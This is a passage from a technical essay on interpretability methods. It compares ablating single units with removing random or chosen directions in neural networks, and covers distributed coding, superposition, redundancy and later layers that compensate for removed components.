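The decoder depends on something in those five directions. It is still unknown whether a change of a given size does more damage along a mixed direction than along a single unit.

### Units against random directions

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran the missing baseline on AlexNet and ResNet18, two networks that classify photographs. One version of AlexNet sorted scenes into 365 classes, such as "bedroom" and "waterfall".

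Zeroing one unit rarely changed overall accuracy by more than a fraction of a percentage point, but it could greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes. Zeroing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. In this network's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units, when zeroed individually, reduced accuracy by over 10% on at least one class.

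To test whether units are special, they applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. This is the same as removing one random direction with the formula above. A rotation preserves length, so removing a direction moves a state by the same squared distance as removing a unit, when averaged over the full set of each.

For each unit and each random direction, Zhou and colleagues recorded the drop in accuracy on the class that its removal damaged most. Removing units caused larger drops than removing random directions. A random baseline is essential for this measure because the largest of 365 drops will be well above the average by chance alone. Removing units also did more damage to overall accuracy, but the difference was so small that they magnified the graph's scale 1,000 times to make it visible.

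The algebra suggests a reason for this contrast. For a simple weighted sum, units and random directions have the same total effect and differ only in how evenly that effect is spread among them. If the evidence for "bedroom" is concentrated in a few units, zeroing one of them does a lot of damage and zeroing most others does none. Every random direction contains a little of the evidence. Accuracy isn't a weighted sum, so this is only an analogy, but it fits both results.

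The advantage of units also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues trained the network with 50% dropout in that layer, the worst class-specific drops became much smaller for all units.

Together, these results and those of Raghu and colleagues suggest that well-chosen mixed directions rank first, single units second and random directions last, though the experiments differ too much for this ordering to be firm. The results don't contradict each other, because single units can be better than random directions but worse than well-chosen mixed ones.

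BLEU is more like overall accuracy than accuracy on one class, so it could miss the kind of effect that Zhou and colleagues found makes units special. A closer parallel to single-class accuracy would be the share of past-tense verbs that become present tense, measured after zeroing one unit and again after removing one random direction.

### Choosing the size and the direction separately

When a researcher removes a direction, the distance depends on whatever activation the state happens to have. Adding a vector instead gives control over both:

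$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ has length 1 and sets the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the distance. The researcher can increase $\alpha$ in small steps to plot how the output changes and compare directions at equal distances.

Daniel (2024) did this in GPT-2 small, halfway through its layers, on about 2 million tokens. The distances went up to 101, while two ordinary states in that layer are about 82 apart on average. Daniel measured the effect as the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities before and after the change, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they diverge.

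The experiment corrected a flaw in an earlier one by Heimersheim, in which each step from a state $h$ toward a target $t$ also subtracted some of $h$, because the direction of movement was $t - h$. Heimersheim had used other real states as targets and, separately, random points with the same mean and covariance as real states. Moving toward a real state changed the output at shorter distances, which had suggested that the model is especially sensitive to meaningful directions.

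Daniel instead used the difference between two states unrelated to the original. These directions changed the output less, and they had barely more effect than random directions with matched covariance. Much of the earlier contrast had come from subtracting the original state. Random directions drawn uniformly, without matched covariance, had a much smaller effect than either.

Erasure, whether by zeroing a unit or removing a direction, also subtracts part of the original state. If subtracting does more damage than adding something unrelated, a researcher should compare an erasure with another erasure rather than with random noise of the same size.

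The choice of random directions can also reverse a conclusion. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each state by a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Replacing GPT-2's states with these approximations had seemed to do a puzzling amount of damage, because random changes of the same size but without matched covariance did far less. When Daniel used random directions with matched covariance, the damage halfway through the model looked ordinary, though results varied between layers.

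One way to choose a direction for its meaning is to subtract the average state over 30 English prompts, such as "The sun rises in the", from the average over their Mandarin versions. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, rotating the state of a new English prompt toward the Mandarin direction changed later layers after a much smaller rotation than random directions needed. The random directions were a strong baseline because they were differences between real states, much like Daniel's. Directions for male to female and for Python to Haskell, two programming languages, had effects after similarly small rotations.

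The later layers barely responded to small rotations in a random direction, possibly because the network suppresses small disturbances that don't correspond to anything it represents. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like the random ones. The experiments did not include single units, so we don't know whether they would behave like random directions too.

A random direction can also be too weak a baseline. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) studies cases in which rewording a multiple-choice question without changing the task makes a language model answer wrongly. Shifting the model's activations along the difference between those for the original and reworded questions repaired 16 of 37 failures. Random directions repaired none in 148 attempts, but directions taken from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 of 148. Some of the effect may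 therefore come from pushing the model toward a letter, which a random baseline alone would not have revealed.

**Changing length or orientation.** Two perturbations of equal size can still differ in kind. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared scaling a state, which changes only its length, with rotating it, which changes only its orientation. They matched the distance $\delta$ between the old and new states by choosing

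$$\text{scale factor} = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{|h|}, \qquad \text{angle} = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2|h|^2}\right)$$

In the two-unit example, scaling (3, 3) by 1.24 or rotating it by 13.5 degrees moves it a distance of 1. The scaling raises the output from 6 to 7.41, while the rotation lowers it only to 5.83.

The language model Pythia-410M showed the opposite pattern. Its states typically had lengths of 15 to 25. At a distance of 1, random rotations raised its prediction error about 43 times as much as scaling did. The ratio fell to 5.4 at a distance of 5 and to 1.4 at a distance of 20. But scaling did more damage on a test of whether the model prefers "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs". At a distance of 5, scaling lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it to 87.9%.

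Even the first result doesn't hold for every model. In another model, TinyLlama, scaling raised the prediction error about five times as much as small rotations did. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the difference comes from how each network rescales its states, but this can't fully explain it, because both kinds of rescaling largely cancel a change in length.

Perturbations that initially move the state by the same distance can also grow by different amounts in later layers. In Pythia-410M, an initial distance of 5 grew to 124 by the last layer for rotations and to 39 for scalings. Zeroing a unit usually changes both the length and the orientation of the state. In the two-unit example, it shortens the state from 4.24 to 3 and rotates it by 45 degrees. Removing (1, 1)/√2 shortens the state to zero without rotating it, so matching the distance would not make the two removals equivalent.

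### How much of a random change reaches the output?

Adding a small vector $v$ to the state changes the output logits by approximately $Jv$, where the Jacobian $J$ contains the slope of every logit with respect to every activation. If $Jv = 0$, the logits barely change. In the two-unit example, $J$ is (1, 1), so $Jv = 0$ for the direction (1, −1)/√2.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) ranks the directions in a language model by how strongly the later layers amplify them, using an average of $J$ over many contexts. The amplification falls quickly down the ranking, so a few directions have most of the effect.

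If only a few directions in a layer influence the output, that would explain why random directions have little effect. Suppose that 60 directions in a layer of 4,096 dimensions are influential and the others do nothing. A random vector of length 1 has on average 60/4,096, or 1.5%, of its squared length in the influential directions, so its component in those directions has a length of only about 0.12.

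In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a stronger claim about steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's states to change some trait of its output, such as formality. They argue that infinitely many vectors have the same effect, because adding any vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$ to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged. When they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, classifiers scored the traits nearly the same as before.

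The mathematical argument is sound for small changes, but the experiment doesn't show that the random vectors left the output unchanged. In a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector did, depending on the trait and the model. The formality score may have stayed the same while other features of the text changed.

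They point out that adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the state √2 times as far as adding the second to the first. If every direction had the same influence, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen are close to that, between 0.67 and 0.73. The lower ratios for Llama are mostly as expected if its steering vectors have more influence than random ones.

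Their estimate that 86% to 94% of directions are inactive is also weak. They based it on how much the activations vary over 200 prompts rather than on $J$, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether the two agree. Activations can vary little along a direction that still matters a lot. If they took one state per prompt, the 200 states can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have looked inactive whatever the network did. The reported shares also don't follow from the formula. In one layer of Llama they count 57 active directions, which leaves 98.6% of the dimensions inactive, but they report 94.3%. All the reported shares match dividing the number of active directions by 1,000 instead of by the size of the layer.

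The evidence from *Shaped SAEs* is more direct and also bears on single units. Averaged over all the units in a layer, the share of a unit's squared length that lies in the influential directions is exactly the same as for a random direction, which is 1.5% in the example with 60 directions. If a few units have much more than that, most of the others must have less. The random rotation of Zhou and colleagues would be a way to look for such units in a translation model with little compute. A researcher could zero each of the 500 encoder units separately, do the same with 500 randomly rotated directions, and compare how unevenly the two sets affect BLEU and verb tense.

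## What do the effects show about distributed representation?

An encoder could represent tense in one unit, in five, or across all 500 units of a layer. Erasing units would affect each arrangement differently, and simple algebra gives the size of the difference.

### What each arrangement predicts

Suppose $k$ units carry a property equally. The property's direction $v$ then has weight $1/\sqrt{k}$ on each of them and zero on the rest of the layer. If the state lies along $v$ with activation $a$, each of the $k$ units has the value $a/\sqrt{k}$ and contributes $a/k$ to the activation. Zeroing one unit therefore removes $1/k$ of the property, while removing the direction removes all of it. Removing the direction also moves the state $\sqrt{k}$ times as far, so it removes only $\sqrt{k}$ times as much of the property per unit of distance.

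| Units that share the property | Loss from zeroing one of them | Loss from zeroing the 50 most important units | Direction's effect relative to one unit's | Same ratio per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 5 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 50 | 7.1 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 10% | 500 | 22.4 |

Real weights are unequal. If unit $i$ has weight $v_i$, zeroing it removes a share $v_i^2$, and the shares sum to 1. A convenient summary is the effective number of units:

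$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

Two units with weights 0.8 and 0.6 have shares of 0.64 and 0.36, which gives an effective number of 1.85.

When a researcher erases the most important units first, a localized property disappears almost at once and a distributed one declines gradually. Erasing 40% of the units in random order removes 40% of a property's signal on average, however the signal is distributed. But suppose the decoder gets the tense right as long as more than half of the tense signal remains. If one unit carries the signal, the tense is already wrong in 40% of the random orders. If 500 units share it equally, the tense stays right in every order until half of them are gone, and then it fails in all of them. A steep early fall under random erasure therefore suggests that a network relies on few units.

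*On the importance of single directions for generalization* used random-order curves in this way on image classifiers. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images also kept their accuracy better as units were erased than the five that did worst.

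These predictions fail when a network has copies of a unit. Zeroing any one copy has almost no effect, just as if 500 units shared the property, so a small effect from every single unit doesn't prove that a property is distributed. The same paper suggests that dropout can encourage such copying. When its networks were trained on shuffled labels with dropout, their accuracy held until the share of units erased reached the share that dropout had switched off in training, and then fell steeply.

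In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) propose a way to test whether a network relies more on single units or on combinations of units. If the network needs single units that respond to curves, zeroing such a unit should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the unit is. If it relies more on combinations, removing a mixed direction that represents curves should do more damage than zeroing any single unit.

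The second condition is too easy to meet. Even with only two units, weighted 0.8 and 0.6, removing the direction does 1.56 times as much damage as zeroing the better unit. A useful test has to measure this ratio and compare it with the table above.

### How the translation results compare

In the English-Spanish model of Bau and colleagues, erasing the top 50 units damaged the translations far more than erasing the bottom 50. If all 500 units mattered equally, erasing either group would have done the same damage.

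This shows that importance is uneven, but it doesn't show how widely the model spreads any one property. Suppose a layer had 500 equally important properties with one unit for each. BLEU would fall in a straight line as units were erased, just as it would if one property were spread over all 500. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need a separate erasure curve for each property, which for tense could plot the share of verbs with the right tense. Neither of the two main translation studies includes such a curve.

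The direction results have a similar limit. Erasing five SVCCA directions and erasing 50 units did similar damage, which could mean that each direction involves about ten units. But the two erasures may have differed in size and in the properties they removed.

For tense, changing one unit was enough to alter most past-tense verbs, which looks like strong evidence for a localized code. The size of the change weakens it. Suppose that $k$ units share tense equally, each with activation $c$ for past and $-c$ for present. To move the state all the way to the present-tense value by changing only one of them, a researcher must set it to

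$$-(2k-1)\,c$$

With 100 units and $c = 0.1$, this is −19.9. The French example needed −20. We would expect a value that large if 100 units shared the tense information, although a single unit could also need it if the decoder gives that unit little weight. The Russian example needed only −1, which is within a unit's normal range. This is better evidence that one unit carries much of the tense information.

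The most informative setting is $\beta = -1$, which moves the unit's activation to its mean for the wanted tense. This should change the tense of most verbs if the unit carries most of the tense information, and of very few if it is one of a hundred units that contribute equally.

### Position and word identity

Position explains up to 92% of a single unit's variance in the English-Spanish model, and eight of MinCorr's top ten units mainly track position. The rankings that combine many units tend to put units that track the identity of the current word at the top instead. Word identity explains 83% to 96% of the variance for seven of LinReg's top ten units.

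At first sight, these figures contradict Bau and colleagues' view that word identity is more distributed than position. Word identity explains 94% of the variance of unit 260 and 96% for units 228 and 494, more than position explains for any unit. If single units track word identity this closely, it is unclear why the model would need many units to represent it.

The percentage measures how well the word predicts the unit's activation, which is different from how well the activation predicts the word. A toy layer with two units and four words shows the difference:

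| Word | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| and | 1 | 1 |
| or | 1 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 1 |
| this | 0 | 0 |

The word explains 100% of the variance of both units. But unit A only separates the conjunctions from the other two words, so it takes both units to identify the word. Like unit A, unit 260 responds mainly to conjunctions. A vocabulary of 30,000 words would need at least 15 such on-off units. Real units take intermediate values and can carry more than one yes-or-no distinction, but each can still depend almost entirely on the word while the word's identity is distributed across units.

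Position is a single number, so one unit that rises steadily through the sentence can fully encode it. The 92% isn't enough to show this, because a unit that alternated between odd and even positions would score 100% and reveal very little. Better evidence comes from Shi, Knight and Yuret, whose best single unit predicted the number of words read so far nearly as well as the whole layer did.

Position therefore seems to be available from any one of many units, which is closer to copying the same information across units than to a localized or distributed code.

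The LinReg ranking is also limited evidence for a distributed code, because at most it shows that *other* models spread the information across units. Units 260 and 139, which both depend mostly on the word, are in MinCorr's top ten as well as LinReg's, so each has a fairly close single counterpart in every other model. Units 494, 317, 367 and 106 are better candidates for a distributed counterpart, because they are in LinReg's top ten but in neither of the top tens based on one-to-one matches.

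### Dozens of units for nouns, a couple for months

Dalvi and colleagues also used their classifier's weights to count the units that carry each word class, by finding how many of the largest weights for each label it took to reach 25% of the total. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen units. The full stop that ends a sentence, question adverbs such as "where" and German postpositions needed fewer than ten each. Names of months needed only a couple, while place names involved many.

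If the classifier had given equal weight to all 2,000 units, the count would have been 500, so even nouns are far from evenly spread across the units. One likely reason for the differences is that some classes contain many more words than others. There are only 12 months, and nine of them are among the words that most activate unit 1925, along with "presidential". There are thousands of nouns, and they have much less in common.

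The counts also depend on how the researchers trained the classifier. They penalized both the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours using few units, and the sum of their squares, which favours sharing weight among units that behave alike. A different balance between these penalties would have changed the counts, though probably not the contrast between nouns and months.

Some units serve more than one class. Dalvi and colleagues found units common to all adjectives and others specific to comparatives or superlatives. They also matched several units for particular forms of the future tense, such as third person singular and plural, to a single unit for the future tense in general. This fits the second half of the definition of a distributed code, that each unit takes part in several properties.

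### Information in the units that ranked last

When Dalvi and colleagues zeroed most of the English-French encoder's units, the original classifier lost accuracy. They also trained a new classifier on only the units they had kept, which tests how much information about word classes those units contain.

| Units kept | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
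| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The original classifier had learned to give the bottom 10% of units little weight, and its accuracy dropped to 15.8% with only those units. A new classifier reached 80.6% with the same units. The drop therefore reflected which units the original classifier relied on rather than where the information was.

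Dalvi and colleagues take the result to show that the information is distributed, but unevenly. However, their simplest baseline, which gives every word its most frequent label, was right 91.6% of the time, more often than the classifier was with either 10% set. The classifier could have reached 80.6% by partly recognizing common words, without the units encoding word classes as such. Running the same test on an untrained encoder would help check this, since 200 units with random weights might also preserve enough about each word to label many of them correctly.

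They also compared the translation encoders with language models. Averaged over four labelling tasks, the retrained classifiers did better with the top 10% of units than with the bottom 10%, by 12.8 percentage points in the translation models and 25.5 points in the language models. They speculate that translation models distribute information more, but note that the translation encoders read in both directions and the language models in only one. If the layers were the same size, a model that reads in one direction would also have half as many units, so 10% would be 100 units instead of 200.

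### Is number more distributed than tense?

Bau and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that number and gender were harder to change than tense because more units share them. One of their results counts against the simplest form of this idea. If many units shared number equally, changing more of them should have helped, but changing more than five made no improvement.

The ranking could explain this. It scores each unit separately, so the top five may be near-copies of one another, and the decoder may not use the lower-ranked ones. In that case, the experiment would have missed the units the decoder uses, and number could be either localized or distributed.

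Changing five units may also have failed because Spanish grammar limits how a noun can change. Moving the states along the whole number or gender direction would help separate these explanations. A well-chosen direction should succeed if the problem is that too many units share the property, but it should fail, as the five units did, if Spanish has no suitable masculine noun.

Recent work on English language models shows that grammatical number can depend on few units. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". In Pythia-1B, which has about 131,000 feed-forward units, 18 units and one attention head carried most of the signal.

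The researchers perturbed groups of units in two ways. They replaced the units' activations with their averages to measure how much the model depended on them, and with the activations from the other sentence to test whether the units were enough to switch the model's preference. For each stage of training, they looked for the smallest group of top-ranked units, all at the subject noun, that produced at least half of the full effect on both tests.

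The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when a diffuse group of units was responsible. Accuracy changed little after that, while the groups responsible were usually smaller. They didn't shrink steadily, with 42 units at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. A network can therefore change how widely it spreads grammatical number across its units while its behaviour stays almost the same, so the low success rate in one LSTM may be weak evidence about how networks represent number in general.

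The answer also depends on which numbers inside the network count as units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) could control the same kind of agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 100 feed-forward units, and about 200 reproduced it almost completely. They counted a unit separately at each word position. When they used the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs instead, they needed about 100 times as many.

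Their explanation is that each inner unit passes through its own nonlinear function, which favors aligning properties with individual units. The output coordinates are weighted sums of the inner units and have no such function. The hidden state of an LSTM is more like the inner units in this respect, because the network applies its nonlinear functions to each coordinate separately.

English subject-verb agreement is a different task from choosing a Spanish noun, so these results don't refute the conjecture about the LSTM, but they show that grammatical number isn't inherently distributed.

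### Do units that respond to one thing matter more?

A unit that responds only to months is easy to describe, and it is tempting to assume that the network needs it more than a unit with no clear pattern. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* tested this assumption in image classifiers. For each unit, the researchers found the class of image with the highest mean activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and the mean over all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$, and calculated

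$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then zeroed each unit separately and compared the damage with the unit's selectivity. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units in that network tended to matter less.

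Differences between layers may explain part of the negative correlation. In that network, selectivity increased with depth and zeroing units in early layers did more damage, so combining the layers could produce a negative correlation even if no individual layer had one. When the researchers calculated the correlation within each layer, early layers still accounted for most of the negative relationship, and later layers showed none.

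These experiments erased one unit at a time, so copies could have hidden the importance of selective units. Erasing a unit also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because it trained with them present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by changing the training itself:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

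Training discourages selective units when $\alpha$ is negative and encourages them when it is positive. On Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, ordinary training gave one network a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 reduced selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Every positive $\alpha$ tested lowered accuracy, and the highest lowered it to about 25%.

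The network might have satisfied the penalty on single-unit selectivity by moving that selectivity into combinations of units, where a single-unit measure would miss it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, though the drop was much smaller in the last two convolutional layers. Most of the network had therefore reduced its selectivity rather than just moving it into combinations.

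This is good evidence that an image classifier can work without highly selective units. It doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has, because a network prevented from having them may have learned a different solution.

When Zhou and colleagues erased units, accuracy fell on particular classes but barely changed overall, which suggests that ordinary networks do use selective units. Leavitt and Morcos add that in another study of image classifiers, erasing selective units one at a time showed that each mattered little, but erasing them in groups showed that they had some benefit, as we would expect if units were copied.

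It is uncertain how far any of this applies to translation. An image classifier's final answer is the class, whereas tense is one of many things a translation has to get right. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* notes that it did not test selectivity for simpler features, which would be a closer parallel to selectivity for tense.

The translation results partly support both sides, because erasing the units that best predict word classes did neither the most nor the least damage. Some highly shared units are also hard to classify. For example, one responds to numbers only at the start of a sentence, apparently to detect items in a list. A researcher could settle the question for a translation model by zeroing each unit separately and correlating its selectivity for tense with the number of verb tenses that change.

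### Superposition

So far, the algebra has assumed that each property has a direction perpendicular to those of the others. A layer of 500 units has room for only 500 such directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies small networks that represent more properties than this by letting the directions overlap, and calls the phenomenon superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the hidden state as a sum over properties:

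$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of property $i$ at the current word, or zero if the property is absent, and $w_i$ is the property's direction.

Suppose two units have to represent three properties: past-tense verb, plural noun and numeral. The directions for these properties can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point as far from one another as possible. At a past-tense verb the state is (1, 0), and the activations along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference, which occurs because the directions overlap. A decoder that treats negative values as zero can correctly find only the past tense. This works because a word rarely has two of these properties at once. Superposition is useful when properties are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time.

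Setting the second unit to zero does not affect the past-tense verb, but it changes the state at a plural noun from (−0.5, 0.87) to (−0.5, 0). The activations along the plural and numeral directions are then both 0.25. The perturbation has weakened the plural activation and produced a numeral activation even though the word is not a numeral, so the decoder can no longer distinguish the two.

Superposition is well suited to representing word identity in an encoder, because the encoder has to distinguish many thousands of words with 500 units, and only one word is the current word at any position. If each word is a separate property, the directions for different words must overlap. The encoder could also represent words as combinations of a smaller set of shared properties, which would require less overlap.

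If the directions in a full-size layer of 500 units are random, each has a typical weight of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, on each unit. Changing one unit by 1 shifts the activation by about 0.045 along every property's direction, which might well be too small to affect the decoder's output. Changing the unit by 20 shifts it by about 0.9 along each direction, nearly the difference between a property being absent and fully present.

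In the hand-picked French example, setting a unit to −20 changed only the verb's tense. This suggests that few other properties depended strongly on that unit, or that the decoder's response levels off at extreme values.

A unit can respond to several properties without superposition. If two units represent tense along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and grammatical number along (1, −1)/√2, the directions are perpendicular, but each unit responds to both properties, and zeroing either unit disturbs both. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues therefore defines superposition by the overlap between directions rather than by what single units respond to.

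Removing a direction can distinguish the two cases, which perturbing a single unit can't do. In the layer with two perpendicular directions, removing the tense direction leaves number intact. In the layer with three overlapping directions, removing the plural direction changes the state at a past-tense verb from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.43), which weakens the past tense by a quarter. A researcher could run the same test on a translation model by removing its tense direction and counting the changes in number and gender. Brinkmann and colleagues did something similar in language models that translate. Side effects on other grammatical properties were rare, so the directions for tense, number and gender probably overlap little in those models.

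## When does a unit's measured effect mislead?

A unit's measured effect can misrepresent how much the network depends on it, and the simplest cause is that other units carry the same information. The measurement itself is exact, because the same model, sentence and replacement value always produce the same output.

### Units that duplicate each other

Suppose a layer has two units with the state $h = (3, 3)$, and the rest of the network outputs

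$$\min(3,\; h_1 + h_2)$$

which is the sum of the two activations or 3, whichever is smaller.

| Units set to zero | Sum | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Unit 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the output depends only on whether the activations of two units sum to more than 3, and each activation is above 3 on its own. Zeroing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the network needs neither. Using the gradient would lead to the same wrong conclusion, since a small change in either activation leaves the sum above 3.

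Writing $L$ for the loss, the interaction between two units is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

$$I(1,2) = L(1,2) - L(1) - L(2)$$

Here the interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. A positive interaction means that each unit can make up for the loss of the other. If the output were $h_1 h_2 / 3$ instead, zeroing either unit would remove all of it, and the interaction would be 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. The separate effects would then add up to 6, twice the effect of zeroing both units.

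Zeroing units two at a time can show that two units duplicate each other, but it misses cases where three units do. If three units each have a value of 3 and the output is $\min(3, h_1 + h_2 + h_3)$, zeroing any two leaves the output at 3. A layer of 500 units has 20.7 million triples, so testing them all is rarely practical.

Erasing units cumulatively in random order avoids this problem. In the two-unit layer, the whole loss of 3 appears when the researcher erases the second unit, whichever one that is. Over many random orders, each unit comes second half the time, so its average drop is 1.5. With three copies, the average is 1 each. In game theory this average is called the Shapley value, and the units' values always sum to the loss from erasing everything. The average doesn't distinguish a duplicated unit from one that contributes 1.5 independently, so it is worth testing pairs of units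 too.

The effects of separate changes can fail to add up even without duplication. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a small network that squares its input. The first unit copies the input to two later units, whose values are then multiplied, so an input of 3 gives 9. Adding 1 to the first unit gives 4 × 4 = 16, an effect of 7. Adding 1 to only one of the later units gives 4 × 3 = 12, an effect of 3. Making both changes gives 5 × 4 = 20, an effect of 11 rather than the sum, 10. The extra 1 is the product of the two changes. Attention also multiplies activations together, so similar interactions can arise in any translation model that uses it.

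Averaging can also hide a unit's effect. Leavitt and Morcos point out that when Zhou and colleagues zeroed units in an image classifier, accuracy fell on some classes but often rose on others, which left overall accuracy about the same. The class that lost accuracy wasn't always the one the unit responded to. In translation, BLEU could hide gains and losses in the same way, but separate counts for masculine and feminine nouns would show them.

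### Later layers that compensate

In the two-unit layer, the second activation stays at 3 whatever happens to the first. But in a deep network, later layers compute their activations from the changed state, and the resulting changes can offset the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. When it happens, the measured effect is too small.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally. Their outcome was the logit of the model's most likely next word. They measured each attention layer's effect on it in two ways:

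- The **direct effect** is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit, with every other layer held at its ordinary value.
- The **total effect** is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond. They averaged over 15 other prompts, because the result varied a lot from one to the next.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that build on it. In one example, after the output of attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 added much more to the logit of the most likely word than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less.

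In the middle of the network, where later layers responded most strongly to a layer's removal, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that directly contributes 1.0 to the logit would then lower it by only 0.3. The response was also quite regular, and at layer 23 the size of the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers changed.

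Compensation of this size can reverse a ranking. If one component contributes 1.0 and later layers restore 70% of it, while another contributes 0.4 and they restore none, the effects measured by ablation are 0.3 and 0.4, and the second component ranks higher. McGrath and colleagues think that later layers are more likely to compensate for more important components, which would make the error systematic.

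Dropout trains a network to cope with missing units, but it can't be the cause here because this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would make robustness to such failures useful.

Two toy functions in the same paper show why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. Suppose a component has activation $x = 3$ and the output is $x$ plus the response of a later layer.

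| | Later layer, intact | Output | Later layer after setting x to 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both rows the direct effect is a loss of 3 and the total effect is zero. In the first row, the component normally supplies the output and has a backup. In the second, the later layer always cancels the component, so it never influences the output. The outputs differ even though the effects are the same in both rows, so a researcher has to look at what the later layer does in the ordinary run.

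Partial cancellation seems to be common even without any perturbation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive Transformer layers add to the state, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (all but GPT-2 and Phi), neighbouring layers tended to add vectors that point in partly opposite directions, while layers further apart did not. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2 on average and −0.4 at the extreme, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

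If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer reverses a fifth of what the first one added. Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the first layer and found that the second layer's correction grows or shrinks with the first layer's contribution. Removing that contribution therefore removes the correction too, so the net loss is only 80% of the direct effect. For directions that the next layer cancels completely, the net loss would be zero.

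The pattern comes from training. In one model, OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, appeared in the middle layers by 21% and grew stronger after that.

Both studies removed or measured whole layers, so it's unclear how much later layers compensate for the loss of one unit out of thousands. The loss may be too small to cause any compensation, or small enough that later layers compensate for it almost completely.

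The remedy is to measure the effect twice, once with later layers free to respond and once with them held at their ordinary values. An encoder unit needs a variation on this, because it affects the output only through the decoder's attention. A researcher can store the attention weights from the ordinary run and reuse them in the perturbed one, so that the change reaches the decoder only through the content of the context vector. Suppose zeroing a unit lowers the log-probability of "apoyó" by 0.7 with the stored weights and by 0.4 when the weights can change. The decoder has then made up for 0.3 by attending to other words. If the second figure were 1.2, the shift in attention would have added 0.5 to the drop.

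### Values the unit never takes

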